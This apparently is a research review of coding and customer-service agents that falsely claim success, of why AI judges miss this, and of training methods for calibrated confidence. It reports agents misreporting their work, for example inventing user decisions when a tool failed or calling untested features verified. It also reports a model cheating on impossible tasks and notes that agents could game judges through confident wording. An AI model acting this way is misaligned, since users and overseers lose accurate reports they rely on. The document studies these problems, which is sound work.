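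Advani could identify success claims without phrase lists in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps, because the coding agents end a run by writing "success" or "fail" into a database. The agents ran on older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder). Of the 1,879 failed runs with a status, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success". This count covers two agent designs and leaves out 1,042 of their runs that stopped without writing a status. If all of those runs failed, the share of failures with a false claim drops to 49%. The two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 71% of these claims were false.

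### Why language-model judges missed false claims

A company usually has no program to check whether its records ended up in the correct state, so it might have a second language model read the log and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges, with five prompts, on 295 of the customer-service runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest AUROC for telling false successes from real ones, at 0.64. Giving the judge the official task specification, which the agent hadn't seen, didn't help (0.63).

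Advani's explanation is that the judges trusted confident wording. Three of them rated runs with completion phrases as less likely to have failed than runs with admissions, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the real outcome. This can only be part of the explanation, because the best AUROC was still only about 0.61 when Advani removed everything the agent had said and showed the judge only the customer's requests and the output of the agent's tools. The judges apparently also had trouble working out from the tool output whether the result was right.

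If a developer trained an agent on such verdicts, the agent could earn better ones just by changing its closing message.

Simple text classifiers did better, reaching an AUROC of about 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks outside their training examples. They count words and word pairs in a run, give more weight to rare ones, and learn from labeled examples which ones are associated with false success. The most important features included "has been", "successfully", "refund of" and "I cannot".

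This result is partly circular. Every false success contains a completion phrase by definition, but Advani did not select the successful runs that way, so detecting the phrases alone improves a classifier's score. When Advani checked for this, removing the 30 most important features lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and a classifier trained on everything except the closing message scored 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone. These scores are close to those reached when the same tasks could appear in both training and test runs, so they may partly reflect learned differences in task difficulty. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70. Advani recommends using such classifiers as a first filter for human review, after some training on examples from the new domain.

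The AppWorld comparison tests how well classifiers and judges distinguish failed runs in which the agent claimed success from failed runs in which it admitted failure. The gap is even larger here, with 0.95 for the classifiers and at most 0.54 for the judges, but a perfect judge would rate both groups as failures and score about 0.5. The classifiers' 0.95 shows that an agent's sequence of actions predicts what it will report, which doesn't help separate false claims of success from true ones.

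### Overselling in real coding sessions

People at work behave differently from simulated customers. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects real sessions between coding agents and open-source developers. It had about 6,000 sessions and 355,000 agent tool calls when its creators described it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Transluce, examined about 8,600 sessions from *SWE-chat* and from Transluce's own work.

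Real sessions have no hidden tests, so the study compares the agent's statements with the evidence in the log. An agent oversells when its messages would lead a reasonable user to believe that the work is better, more complete or better checked than the log supports. This includes claiming certainty about something the agent never checked, leaving out errors that appeared in the output, and inventing results. Overselling therefore covers more than false claims of success. An agent that says it ran the tests when it didn't is overselling even if the code works, and a reward based on hidden tests would not penalize the false statement.

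Claude Opus 5 read each session and decided whether the agent had oversold its work and whether the case was severe. A case is severe if the false claim covers something like untested code going live, or if the conduct is flagrant. In one severe case, a planning routine was meant to ask the user questions and record the answers, but the question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. Each time, the agent invented an answer and saved it as the user's decision. In a milder case, an agent listed a new sidebar link under "Verified working" although it couldn't see the page without logging in.

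To limit false alarms among the severe cases, the researchers had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write the best argument that the agent had done nothing wrong in each one and then decide whether to overturn the verdict. They reviewed the disagreements and revised the judge's instructions, which also tell it to answer "not severe" when the evidence is unclear. The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the 4,788 public sessions, or about 86 of them, and some overselling in 34.7%. The larger figure is less certain because the second model checked only severe cases.

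In Transluce's own 3,627 sessions, the same judge found overselling in 5.7% and severe cases in 0.1%. That sixfold gap suggests that the users and their tasks matter a great deal, which is one reason not to rank models on these data. Some models also have few sessions. Claude Opus 4.7 oversold in 17% of its 46 public sessions and Haiku 4.5 in 62% of its 37, while Opus 4.6 accounts for 3,741 of the 4,788. Developers also choose models to suit the job, so each model worked on different tasks. The researchers note that a fair comparison would require running the same tasks with each model.

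### What developers complain about

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a different signal, the user's objections. They collected 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from the SWE-chat collection, so their findings are not fully independent of Transluce's. GPT-5.4 looked for points where the developer corrected the agent or complained. A second pass rejected nearly half of these because the log didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

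In 22.6% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work. Typically it said that a feature worked, an upload had finished or the tests had passed, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. Only violated instructions (38.3%) and misread requests (27.0%) were more common complaints.

The share of complaints that were about false reports rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but total complaints per user message fell, so false reports didn't necessarily become more frequent. The rise isn't statistically significant when editor and command-line sessions are analyzed separately. It may partly reflect the growing use of command-line agents, where false reports make up 27% of complaints, compared with 20% in editors.

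Tang and colleagues also estimated the harm across all kinds of complaint. In 90.5% of episodes the developer lost only effort or trust, 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. The agent corrected itself without being told in only 3% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution.

These figures probably understate the harm from false claims of success, because the data include only problems that the developer noticed and mentioned. False claims do the most damage when nobody notices them. The severity labels are also the least reliable in the study, with GPT-5.4 matching the human experts on 64% of them.

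### A heavy user's account, and a laboratory's figures

Logs may not show problems that a user discovers weeks later. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes that the models he used, mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished.

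In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could run several operations at once and be interrupted. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but never made the program use them. The old tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the agent described the leftover code as an "additive approach" that kept older versions available. In another case, a script for setting up new computers printed errors, but the agent reported only that the job was done.

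Greenblatt added a second AI to review the work, which helped, but write-ups sometimes persuaded the reviewer too. This fits Advani's finding about judges and confident wording. Greenblatt suspects that training causes the problem, because graders may reward work that merely looks complete when tasks are hard to check.

His account is one person's experience, and he says his usage is unusual. He gives agents very difficult tasks, often not ordinary programming, and lets them run for a long time without supervision. He expects the problems to be much rarer when someone works closely with an agent on routine code. Some people told him overselling was less of a problem in OpenAI's Codex. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that this behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year, at least for tasks like his, but he expects it to persist on work that even experts find hard to judge.

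Many people at AI companies disagree with Greenblatt and consider current models well aligned. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, calls it the best-aligned model the company had released by almost all of its measures. Greenblatt, who had not used the model, doubts that this would hold for his kind of work. He suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its models to its own measures, that a fixed set of test tasks becomes easier as models improve, and that commercial incentives may favour a flattering description.

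He also cites the card's finding that Mythos Preview cheated about 20% of the time on tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, even with clear instructions not to. This figure doesn't measure how often the model describes its work falsely, so it can't settle the disagreement about overselling.

### Why the rates differ so much

The published rates range from under 2% to 76%, largely because the studies count different things and divide by different totals. The last column below makes the rates more comparable by giving each as a share of all runs or sessions.

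| Records | What counts | Out of | Rate | Share of all runs or sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service runs | Completion phrase after a failure | 1,730 failed runs | 36% | 6% |
| AppWorld runs, two designs | Status "success" after a failure | 1,879 failed runs with a status | 76% | 41% |
| Complaints in coding sessions | Misreported work | 16,118 episodes | 23% | at most 18% |
| Public coding sessions | Any overselling | 4,788 sessions | 35% | 35% |
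| Public coding sessions | Severe overselling | 4,788 sessions | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own sessions | Any overselling | 3,627 sessions | 5.7% | 5.7% |

Much of the gap between the first two rows comes from how often the agents failed. The customer-service agents completed 82% of their tasks, so they had few failures to misreport, while the older agents in AppWorld failed most of theirs.

We can't tell from the coding sessions what share of failures agents reported as successes, since nobody knows how many pieces of work failed. The judge also counts a session if any one of its claims is false, even if the agent later corrects it. In the complaint data, 22.6% of the episodes were false reports, or about 3,640 across 20,574 sessions. At most 18% of sessions had one, and fewer if some had several. That is about half the overselling rate in the public sessions, which is plausible because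 developers have to notice a false claim before they can complain about it, but the comparison is rough because the two sets of sessions differ.

### Whether the agent knew

None of these rates measures lying. Advani's labels depend on the words in a message and the state of a database, and Transluce's definition of overselling explicitly doesn't require intent. A few logs contain evidence that the agent knew its report was false, as when an agent writes in its reasoning that a check never ran but reports that it passed. Transluce counts such cases as severe, but the 1.8% also includes cases that are severe only because of their consequences. For 48% of the false reports in the complaint data, GPT-5.4 could not determine the cause from the log.

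Greenblatt reports that when an agent had claimed to be finished and he asked whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. The agent could therefore tell that its work was incomplete, at least once he asked. But the question may suggest the answer. He mentions that when he asked a model to look for issues, it sometimes took this as a hint that there was one. Asking the same question after tasks the agent had completed would show how often it wrongly says it hadn't finished.

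## Training experiments on single answers, and transfer to open-ended work

Agents often claim success when they have failed, and the probabilities of success that models give when asked are usually too high. Several groups have tried to correct this through training, mostly on single answers to questions, because a program or a second model can easily check hundreds of thousands of them.

### From copied targets to rewarded outcomes

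In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence in an answer. Fine-tuning gives a model examples to imitate, so each example needed a confidence figure. Because nobody can observe the true chance that a particular answer is right, they used the model's average accuracy on similar questions. Li and colleagues object that this treats all the questions in a group as equivalent. SaySelf, a 2024 method, instead based its figures on how consistently the model answered the same question.

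A proper scoring rule makes such figures unnecessary, because the reward depends only on the stated confidence and whether the answer was right. SaySelf also used a Brier reward, and *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) used a logarithmic one. Both rewarded only the confidence, whereas Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), scores the answer and the confidence together.

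### Why training for correctness alone produces overconfidence

Damani and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on the version of HotpotQA with deleted texts. One copy earned a point for each right answer and nothing for its confidence. They tested it on HotpotQA questions with both relevant texts present, and on six sets of questions about other subjects. On all seven sets, its calibration error equaled the share of questions it got wrong. It got 12% right on SimpleQA, with a calibration error of 0.88, and 91% right on CommonsenseQA, a set about everyday knowledge, with an error of 0.09. A model that always claims to be almost certain would produce this pattern. The trained copy's AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence didn't help pick out the right answers.

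The model was overconfident before this training too. It got 40% of the HotpotQA questions right and stated an average confidence of about 93%. Training raised its accuracy to 63%, which lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37. On the other six sets, where accuracy hardly changed, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

The reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so something else must raise that confidence. A guess never scores lower than an admission of ignorance, so training favours reasoning that commits to an answer, and that reasoning gives the model little basis for stating a low number. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, add that training towards a single correct answer often suppresses the alternatives, so the model keeps giving the same answer. This account is plausible, but the experiments compare models before and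 after training and don't isolate the cause.

The trained model still has some information about its likely mistakes. On HotpotQA, the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.72, while its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance.

Correctness training raises calibration error by varying amounts. When Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the error rose only from 0.34 to 0.36 on HotpotQA and from 0.28 to 0.29 elsewhere. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained the same model on maths problems, and its error on other subjects rose from 0.34 to 0.48.

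### When the learning algorithm distorts a good reward

A model can also become overconfident even when its reward favours honest probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, traced one such case to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training models to reason. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and the standard version then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation.

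Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group contains the predictions 60%, 70% and 80%. Under the logarithmic rule, they earn −0.51, −0.36 and −0.22 if the event happens. If it doesn't, they earn −0.92, −1.20 and −1.61, which are more than twice as far apart. Because of this wider gap, 80% earns less on average than 70%. Dividing each set of rewards by its standard deviation makes the two sets equally spread, so the larger loss no longer counts for more. The table shows how strongly the algorithm encourages each prediction on average.

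| Prediction | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.005 | −0.53 |
| 70% | +0.017 | +0.08 |
| 80% | −0.012 | +0.45 |

With the division, the algorithm favours the prediction closest to the more likely outcome, much as a reward based on absolute error does. The model's predictions therefore rise to 80%, then 90%, and eventually the top of the scale.

Bereket and Leskovec tested this on a toy model that predicted yes-or-no outcomes for 20 categories of question. With standard GRPO, the model predicted 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and 1% for every category below. Without the division, its calibration error fell from 0.24 to 0.002. They also trained Qwen3-4B on results from laboratory experiments to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy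 was nearly the same, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the fault.

The distortion arises when all the predictions in a group share one outcome, as when a model rates the same finished answer several times. In RLCR, each response in a group contains its own answer, which may be right when others are wrong, so the example doesn't apply directly. Damani and colleagues still removed the division because they thought this might help with badly miscalibrated examples.

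### Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards

An RLCR model writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1, in that order. The HotpotQA prompt tells the model to name specific doubts, such as an ambiguity in the question or another approach that would lead to a different answer, but not to suggest fixes. It also allows the model to write that there are no further problems. The reward is Y − (q − Y)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The model also gets a reward for keeping to the format.

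Damani and colleagues trained one model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 problems from BigMath. They kept only maths problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. For HotpotQA, an answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly. Each model wrote 32 responses to each question.

The experiments compared RLCR with several ways of adding confidence estimates to the model trained only for correctness. One used a classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to predict whether the first copy's answers were right. Another used a probe on the model's activations, and a third used the average probability of the answer's words. The table shows results for the models trained on HotpotQA, and its last three columns give averages over the six other datasets.

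| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness + classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness + probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
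| Correctness + word probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR was about as accurate as correctness training, as the 0.9-point difference is well within the three-point margin of error. Its estimates were close to the right level on average and ranked answers fairly well. But they were only somewhat more useful to a reviewer than the base rate, with a Brier score of 0.21 compared with 0.24 for always stating 62%.

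On maths, accuracy was again almost equal (72.7% against 72.9%), and RLCR lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The classifier had the same calibration error but a better AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. The RLCR model's written analyses of maths problems were mostly generic, so Damani and colleagues trained another copy that first imitated 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Its AUROC on maths rose to 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, against 50.9% for ordinary RLCR. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a prompt instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

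The reward reduced calibration error more than the instruction to reflect did. When Damani and colleagues gave the correctness-only model the same prompt, including the analysis step, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

One SimpleQA question asks who won an oceanography award in 2018. The RLCR model and the correctness-only model gave different wrong names. The RLCR model wrote in its analysis that the person it named wasn't well known in the field, and it stated a confidence of 25%, while the correctness-only model stated 100%. The RLCR model was no more accurate on SimpleQA as a whole, but its low confidence on this question would have given a reader some warning.

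### What other methods score and what they cost in accuracy

The main methods differ in which part of the output earns the reward.

| Study | What the training scores | Does it reward better answers? |
|---|---|---|
| *Rewarding Doubt* | Confidence in an answer already given, with a logarithmic rule | No |
| Li and colleagues | The probabilities of all possible confidence figures for a fixed answer, with squared error | No |
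| Damani and colleagues | Answer and confidence together | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Answer and confidence together, with a rule averaged over thresholds for answering | Yes |
| Lee and Lee | Answer, confidence in the answer and confidence in the reasoning | Yes |

*Rewarding Doubt* scores only the confidence, so that training does not change the model's answers. Damani and colleagues tested a version of this with a Brier reward, starting from the correctness-only model. When they applied the reward only to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. When they applied it to the whole response, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, the same deliberate failure that Tan and colleagues observed. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting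 point because its outputs have lost much of their variety. Ma and colleagues, however, got better results from training answers and confidence separately than from training them together.

Li and colleagues' method, ConfTuner, directly adjusts the probabilities of all the confidence figures instead of using reinforcement learning. Training on HotpotQA reduced calibration error from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model and from 0.68 to 0.10 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B, which remained badly overconfident.

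Wu and colleagues measure how much a model improves its ratio of right to wrong answers by withholding the answers it is unsure about. On hard maths problems, their small four-billion-parameter model improved this ratio by 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. This doesn't mean the small model is more reliable overall, because the measure compares each model with its own unfiltered answers, and a model that makes more mistakes has more to filter out.

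Lee and Lee start from the RLCR reward, which scores the model's confidence q in its answer, and also have the model state a confidence r in its reasoning. If the answer is right, they subtract a penalty proportional to (q − r)², to discourage the model from being sure of an answer when it doubts the reasoning behind it. If the answer is wrong, the penalty is proportional to r². The combined reward, called RL-ARC, is no longer a proper scoring rule. If both penalties have the same weight as the Brier term, the q that maximizes expected reward for an answer with probability p of being right is p/(1 + p(1 − p)), which is 40% when p is 50%.

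They trained three models on maths, tested them on six sets of maths problems and six sets about other subjects, and averaged the results.

| Model and training | Maths accuracy | Calibration error | Other subjects: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, method of Wu and colleagues | 54.8% | 0.23 | 47.0% | 0.51 | 0.22 |
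| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, method of Wu and colleagues | 66.0% | 0.17 | 51.4% | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, correctness only | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.52 | 0.53 |
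| Llama-8B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.64 | 0.19 |

With the two Qwen models, no calibration method lowered maths accuracy by more than about two points. RLCR reduced the Llama model's accuracy by more than seven points, and RL-ARC recovered nearly five of them. Two of the six maths sets have only 30 problems each, so one problem in either set moves the average by about half a point, and differences of one or two points mean little.

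The understatement built into RL-ARC doesn't seem to explain its better calibration. When Lee and Lee used only the penalty for wrong answers, which makes an honest estimate the best choice, the calibration error on other subjects was 0.15, slightly lower than with both penalties.

In Puri and colleagues' comparison, which used Qwen3-8B, RLCR raised accuracy from 50% to 55% on medical diagnoses but lowered it from 19% to 17% on HotpotQA questions with missing texts and from 29% to 27% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks with unit tests. Together with the losses that Ma and colleagues found on hard problems, these results suggest that rewarding calibration usually doesn't reduce accuracy much, but that the loss depends on the model and on how hard the task is.

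### New questions and new subjects

A developer can train only on tasks with checkable answers but would like honest estimates on all tasks. The easiest form of transfer is to new questions of the same kind, where RLCR's calibration error was 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.05 on BigMath. The HotpotQA figure depends on exact matching, so the model learned to predict whether its wording would match the reference. Asked for an actor's nationality, the RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence. The reference answer was "Lithuanian-born French", so a largely correct answer would have counted as wrong.

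The model's predictions about its own answers are clearly worse when it moves to another subject with checkable answers. The table shows results for the model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, GPQA expert-level science questions, and GSM8K school maths problems. A program checked the maths answers, and a small Llama model judged the rest against reference answers. The last column gives the score for always stating the model's overall accuracy on that set as the confidence.

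| Test set | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GPQA | 42% | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K | 86% | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to an average of 0.21 elsewhere, while the AUROC hardly changed (0.69 on HotpotQA and an average of 0.68 elsewhere). The model could still rank its answers in new subjects by how likely they were to be correct, but its probability estimates were too high or too low overall. It clearly beat a constant forecast only on TriviaQA.

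The model's confidence estimates stayed too close to the middle of the range. If nearly all its calibration errors on each set ran in the same direction, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of only 15 points, while its accuracy differed by 79 points. When asked the same question repeatedly, it also gave several contradictory answers with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

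Training on maths transferred less well. RLCR's AUROC fell from 0.67 on maths to 0.60 on other subjects, and its calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.25. In Lee and Lee's experiments, RLCR and RL-ARC both gave Qwen2.5-7B an AUROC of 0.54 on other subjects, about the same as the untrained model's 0.53. Its calibration error still fell from 0.49 to 0.20 with RLCR and 0.16 with RL-ARC. The training mainly lowered that model's confidence on other subjects and left it almost unable to tell right answers from wrong ones.

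ConfTuner shows a similar drop. The Llama model's calibration error was 0.04 on HotpotQA and averaged 0.13 on four unseen datasets, compared with 0.23 for the untrained model. Qwen2.5-7B showed no gain on GSM8K. Li and colleagues trained models on percentages and then asked them for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence. These models still ranked their answers better than models trained with other methods, so they had learned more than which percentages to write.

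### Long texts with a confidence for each sentence

A long answer can be right in some places and wrong in others. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a long factual answer. Another model compared each sentence with supporting documents and rated its accuracy on the same scale. The reward was logarithmic and averaged over the sentences. A half-right sentence can be rated 5, and under this rule the model does best by stating the average rating it expects.

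This reward for confidence doesn't penalize false sentences if the model gives them low scores. It can also encourage a model to write sentences too trivial to be wrong, so Zhang and colleagues added rewards for informative text and for keeping to the format. They tested the models on fixed texts too, where the models could choose only the scores. Whether they scored their own text or fixed texts, the trained models gave better-calibrated scores than earlier methods on three sets of long questions, including sets outside the training subject.

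These models trained on long texts, so the results don't show how much prediction accuracy is lost when a model trained on short answers starts writing long ones. They show that the reward works if a developer has a checker that can rate every sentence. The checker is a language model, so the score predicts the checker's rating, including its mistakes. The rating covers only facts that the documents mention.

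Wu and colleagues trained a model to divide its final solution into steps and state its confidence in each, using only whether the final answer was right as the label. On the same hard maths problems, highlighting uncertain steps improved the ratio of right to wrong claims by 0.183 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 0.806 when the model withheld whole answers. The two figures have different starting ratios, but the gap suggests that a label for the final answer teaches the model much less about individual steps than about whole answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 0.019 on the step measure.

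### Work with no automatic check

Zhang and colleagues chose factual accuracy partly because people can assess it more objectively than creativity or coherence. None of the training experiments above tests the model's estimates on work without a checkable answer, so they don't show how much less accurate the estimates become on such work.

To measure it, a researcher would first have to decide what the estimate predicts. The estimate could be the chance that two of three expert readers accept an essay. Readers differ, so the outcome would be partly random even if the model judged its own work perfectly. Bereket and Leskovec's gene experiment shows that a model can learn to predict such noisy outcomes if someone collects them. They also found that Qwen3-4B predicted the laboratory results somewhat better than chance before any training on the task.

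Lee and Lee's measure of confidence in reasoning comes closest to testing unlabelled work. Their reward never uses a verdict on the reasoning, yet RL-ARC made the stated confidence in the reasoning much more accurate, as judged by a model that Lee and Lee warn makes mistakes. The reward also trains the model to lower this confidence whenever the final answer is wrong. Since bad reasoning usually leads to wrong answers, the model may simply be predicting a second time whether its answer is correct.

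### Doubt, question types and base rates

Calibration could transfer because the model has one internal signal of doubt for every subject, and training teaches it to report that signal. The word probabilities of the correctness-only model fit this idea, since they contained information that its stated confidence didn't. Outside estimators also transferred less well than models that rated their own answers. A classifier trained on HotpotQA answers had an AUROC of 0.66 there and 0.58 on other subjects, while RLCR's hardly fell. In Lee and Lee's experiments with Qwen3-8B, an outside estimator's AUROC fell from 0.83 on maths to 0.57 elsewhere, and RL-ARC's fell from 0.83 to 0.69. On new subjects, a model that rates its own answers seems to use information that an outside estimator trained on one subject doesn't learn to use.

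Damani and colleagues offer two other possible reasons for RLCR's better transfer. Writing out doubts may help, and so may the model's changing accuracy during training, which forces it to keep adjusting its estimates instead of fitting one fixed set of answers. Of the three explanations, they tested only writing out doubts. When the RLCR model skipped its written analysis, its calibration error on the six other sets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. The correctness-only model's error was 0.46, so writing out doubts accounts for only part of the gain.

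A model could seem to have a signal of doubt when it has only learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, such as those with a missing text. Those cues might mean nothing in another subject. It might also learn the base rate of its training set and keep stating a confidence near it. There is some evidence for this second habit. The model trained on maths got 69% of its BigMath test problems right, and the one trained on modified HotpotQA got 44% of its test questions right. On SimpleQA, where both got 12% right, their average confidence was about 66% and 46% respectively. On CommonsenseQA, however, the maths-trained model was slightly less confident than the other, so the base rate isn't the whole explanation.

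The most informative test is the within-task AUROC, which compares right and wrong attempts at the same question, in a subject the model hasn't trained on. A model that relies on the base rate or the type of question would score about 0.5. Damani and colleagues ran a similar test, in which the HotpotQA-trained model answered each question several times and they took a vote among the answers. Weighting each vote by the stated confidence gave better accuracy, on average over all seven sets, than counting votes equally, so the confidence must contain some information about individual answers. Most published AUROCs can't show this because they use one answer per question.

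A second test would check whether a model's estimates of its own accuracy depend on how often it succeeded in training. A researcher could train two copies of a model on the same subject, one on mostly easy questions and one on mostly hard ones, and then ask both to estimate their chances of success on a third set, on which they are equally accurate. If their estimates differ, the success rate in training still affects them.

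### From single answers to long tasks with tools

The models in these experiments had between four and nine billion parameters and usually answered a question in a few hundred words. A calibration reward that works for them may work less well for an agent that spends hours on a coding project.

One reason is the amount of agent time required. Damani and colleagues trained on 32 responses to each of 20,000 questions, or 640,000 scored attempts in one pass through the data. If each attempt were a half-hour coding task, the same training would take 320,000 hours of agent time. A developer would have to train on far fewer outcomes, with a single result for thousands of actions. Hidden tests contain errors, so these results would also be less reliable than checks on numerical answers.

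Confidence is harder to define during a long task. Wu and colleagues left the model's reasoning out of their step-by-step estimates because a correct step can lower the chance of success, as when the model notices an earlier mistake. The same thing happens in a coding agent's work whenever a test correctly exposes a bug.

An agent that is unsure of its work can also run a test, read the documentation or ask the user before submitting it. The models in these experiments had no way to check their answers, so the results don't show whether a calibration reward would lead an agent to check its work or only to report a lower probability of success.

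## Training experiments on acting agents and on separate honesty reports

Several groups have extended calibration rewards from single answers to agents that take actions. The results are less clear than for single answers, because an agent's estimate can improve in several ways that aggregate scores don't distinguish. Other groups have trained models to report their own lapses in words instead of giving a probability.

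### A stated chance of success at every step

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At each turn, the agent receives the task, a log of its past actions, a description of what it can see and a list of allowed actions. It copies one action from the list and then writes its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt will succeed.

Each round of training covers four tasks with six attempts at each, and every step is labeled with the result of its attempt. If two of the six attempts succeed, the average result is 0.33, so every step in a successful attempt gets 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 and every step in a failed one gets −0.33. Each step also gets a Brier reward for its stated confidence, minus the group's average. Before that subtraction, a step with 80% confidence gets 0.96 if the attempt succeeded and 0.36 if it failed.

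The algorithm credits each step only with the accuracy of its own estimate, so it doesn't reinforce a later action for making an earlier low estimate come true. The estimate does affect the credit for the action taken in the same step. If the agent states confidence c, a success earns 2c more credit than a failure, compared with 1 more without the confidence reward. Failure never earns more than success, but at 10% confidence the extra credit for success is only a fifth of the usual amount.

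Hathidara worried that stated confidence would collapse to 0% or 100%, so all four rewards in the live experiments include an extra term. Two add a bonus of at most 0.1 for confidence near 50%, and the other two add a bonus for distance from the group's average confidence. None of the four is a proper scoring rule. When the first bonus is added to a plain Brier reward, an agent with a true chance p of success maximizes its expected reward by stating (p + 0.2)/1.4, so an agent with a 5% chance should state about 18%.

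### Results on recorded attempts

Before the live experiments, Hathidara trained on recordings of the untrained agent in ALFWorld, TextWorld (a set of text adventure games) and WebShop (the simulated shopping site). The model received a recording up to some step, then wrote the next action and its confidence. Half of the reward depended on reproducing the recorded action. The table gives the AUROC on recordings the model hadn't trained on.

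| Simulation | Before training | After training | Step number and output length alone | After training, with those two factors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

In two of the three simulations, a formula that ignores the agent's confidence ranked steps better than the trained agent did. Some real information remained after Hathidara removed what the formula could explain.

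Before training, the spread of the model's word probabilities predicted success with an AUROC of 0.74 in ALFWorld, 0.67 in TextWorld and 0.81 in WebShop, far better than its stated confidence did. Training may therefore have taught the model to report information it already had, as the experiments on single answers also suggest.

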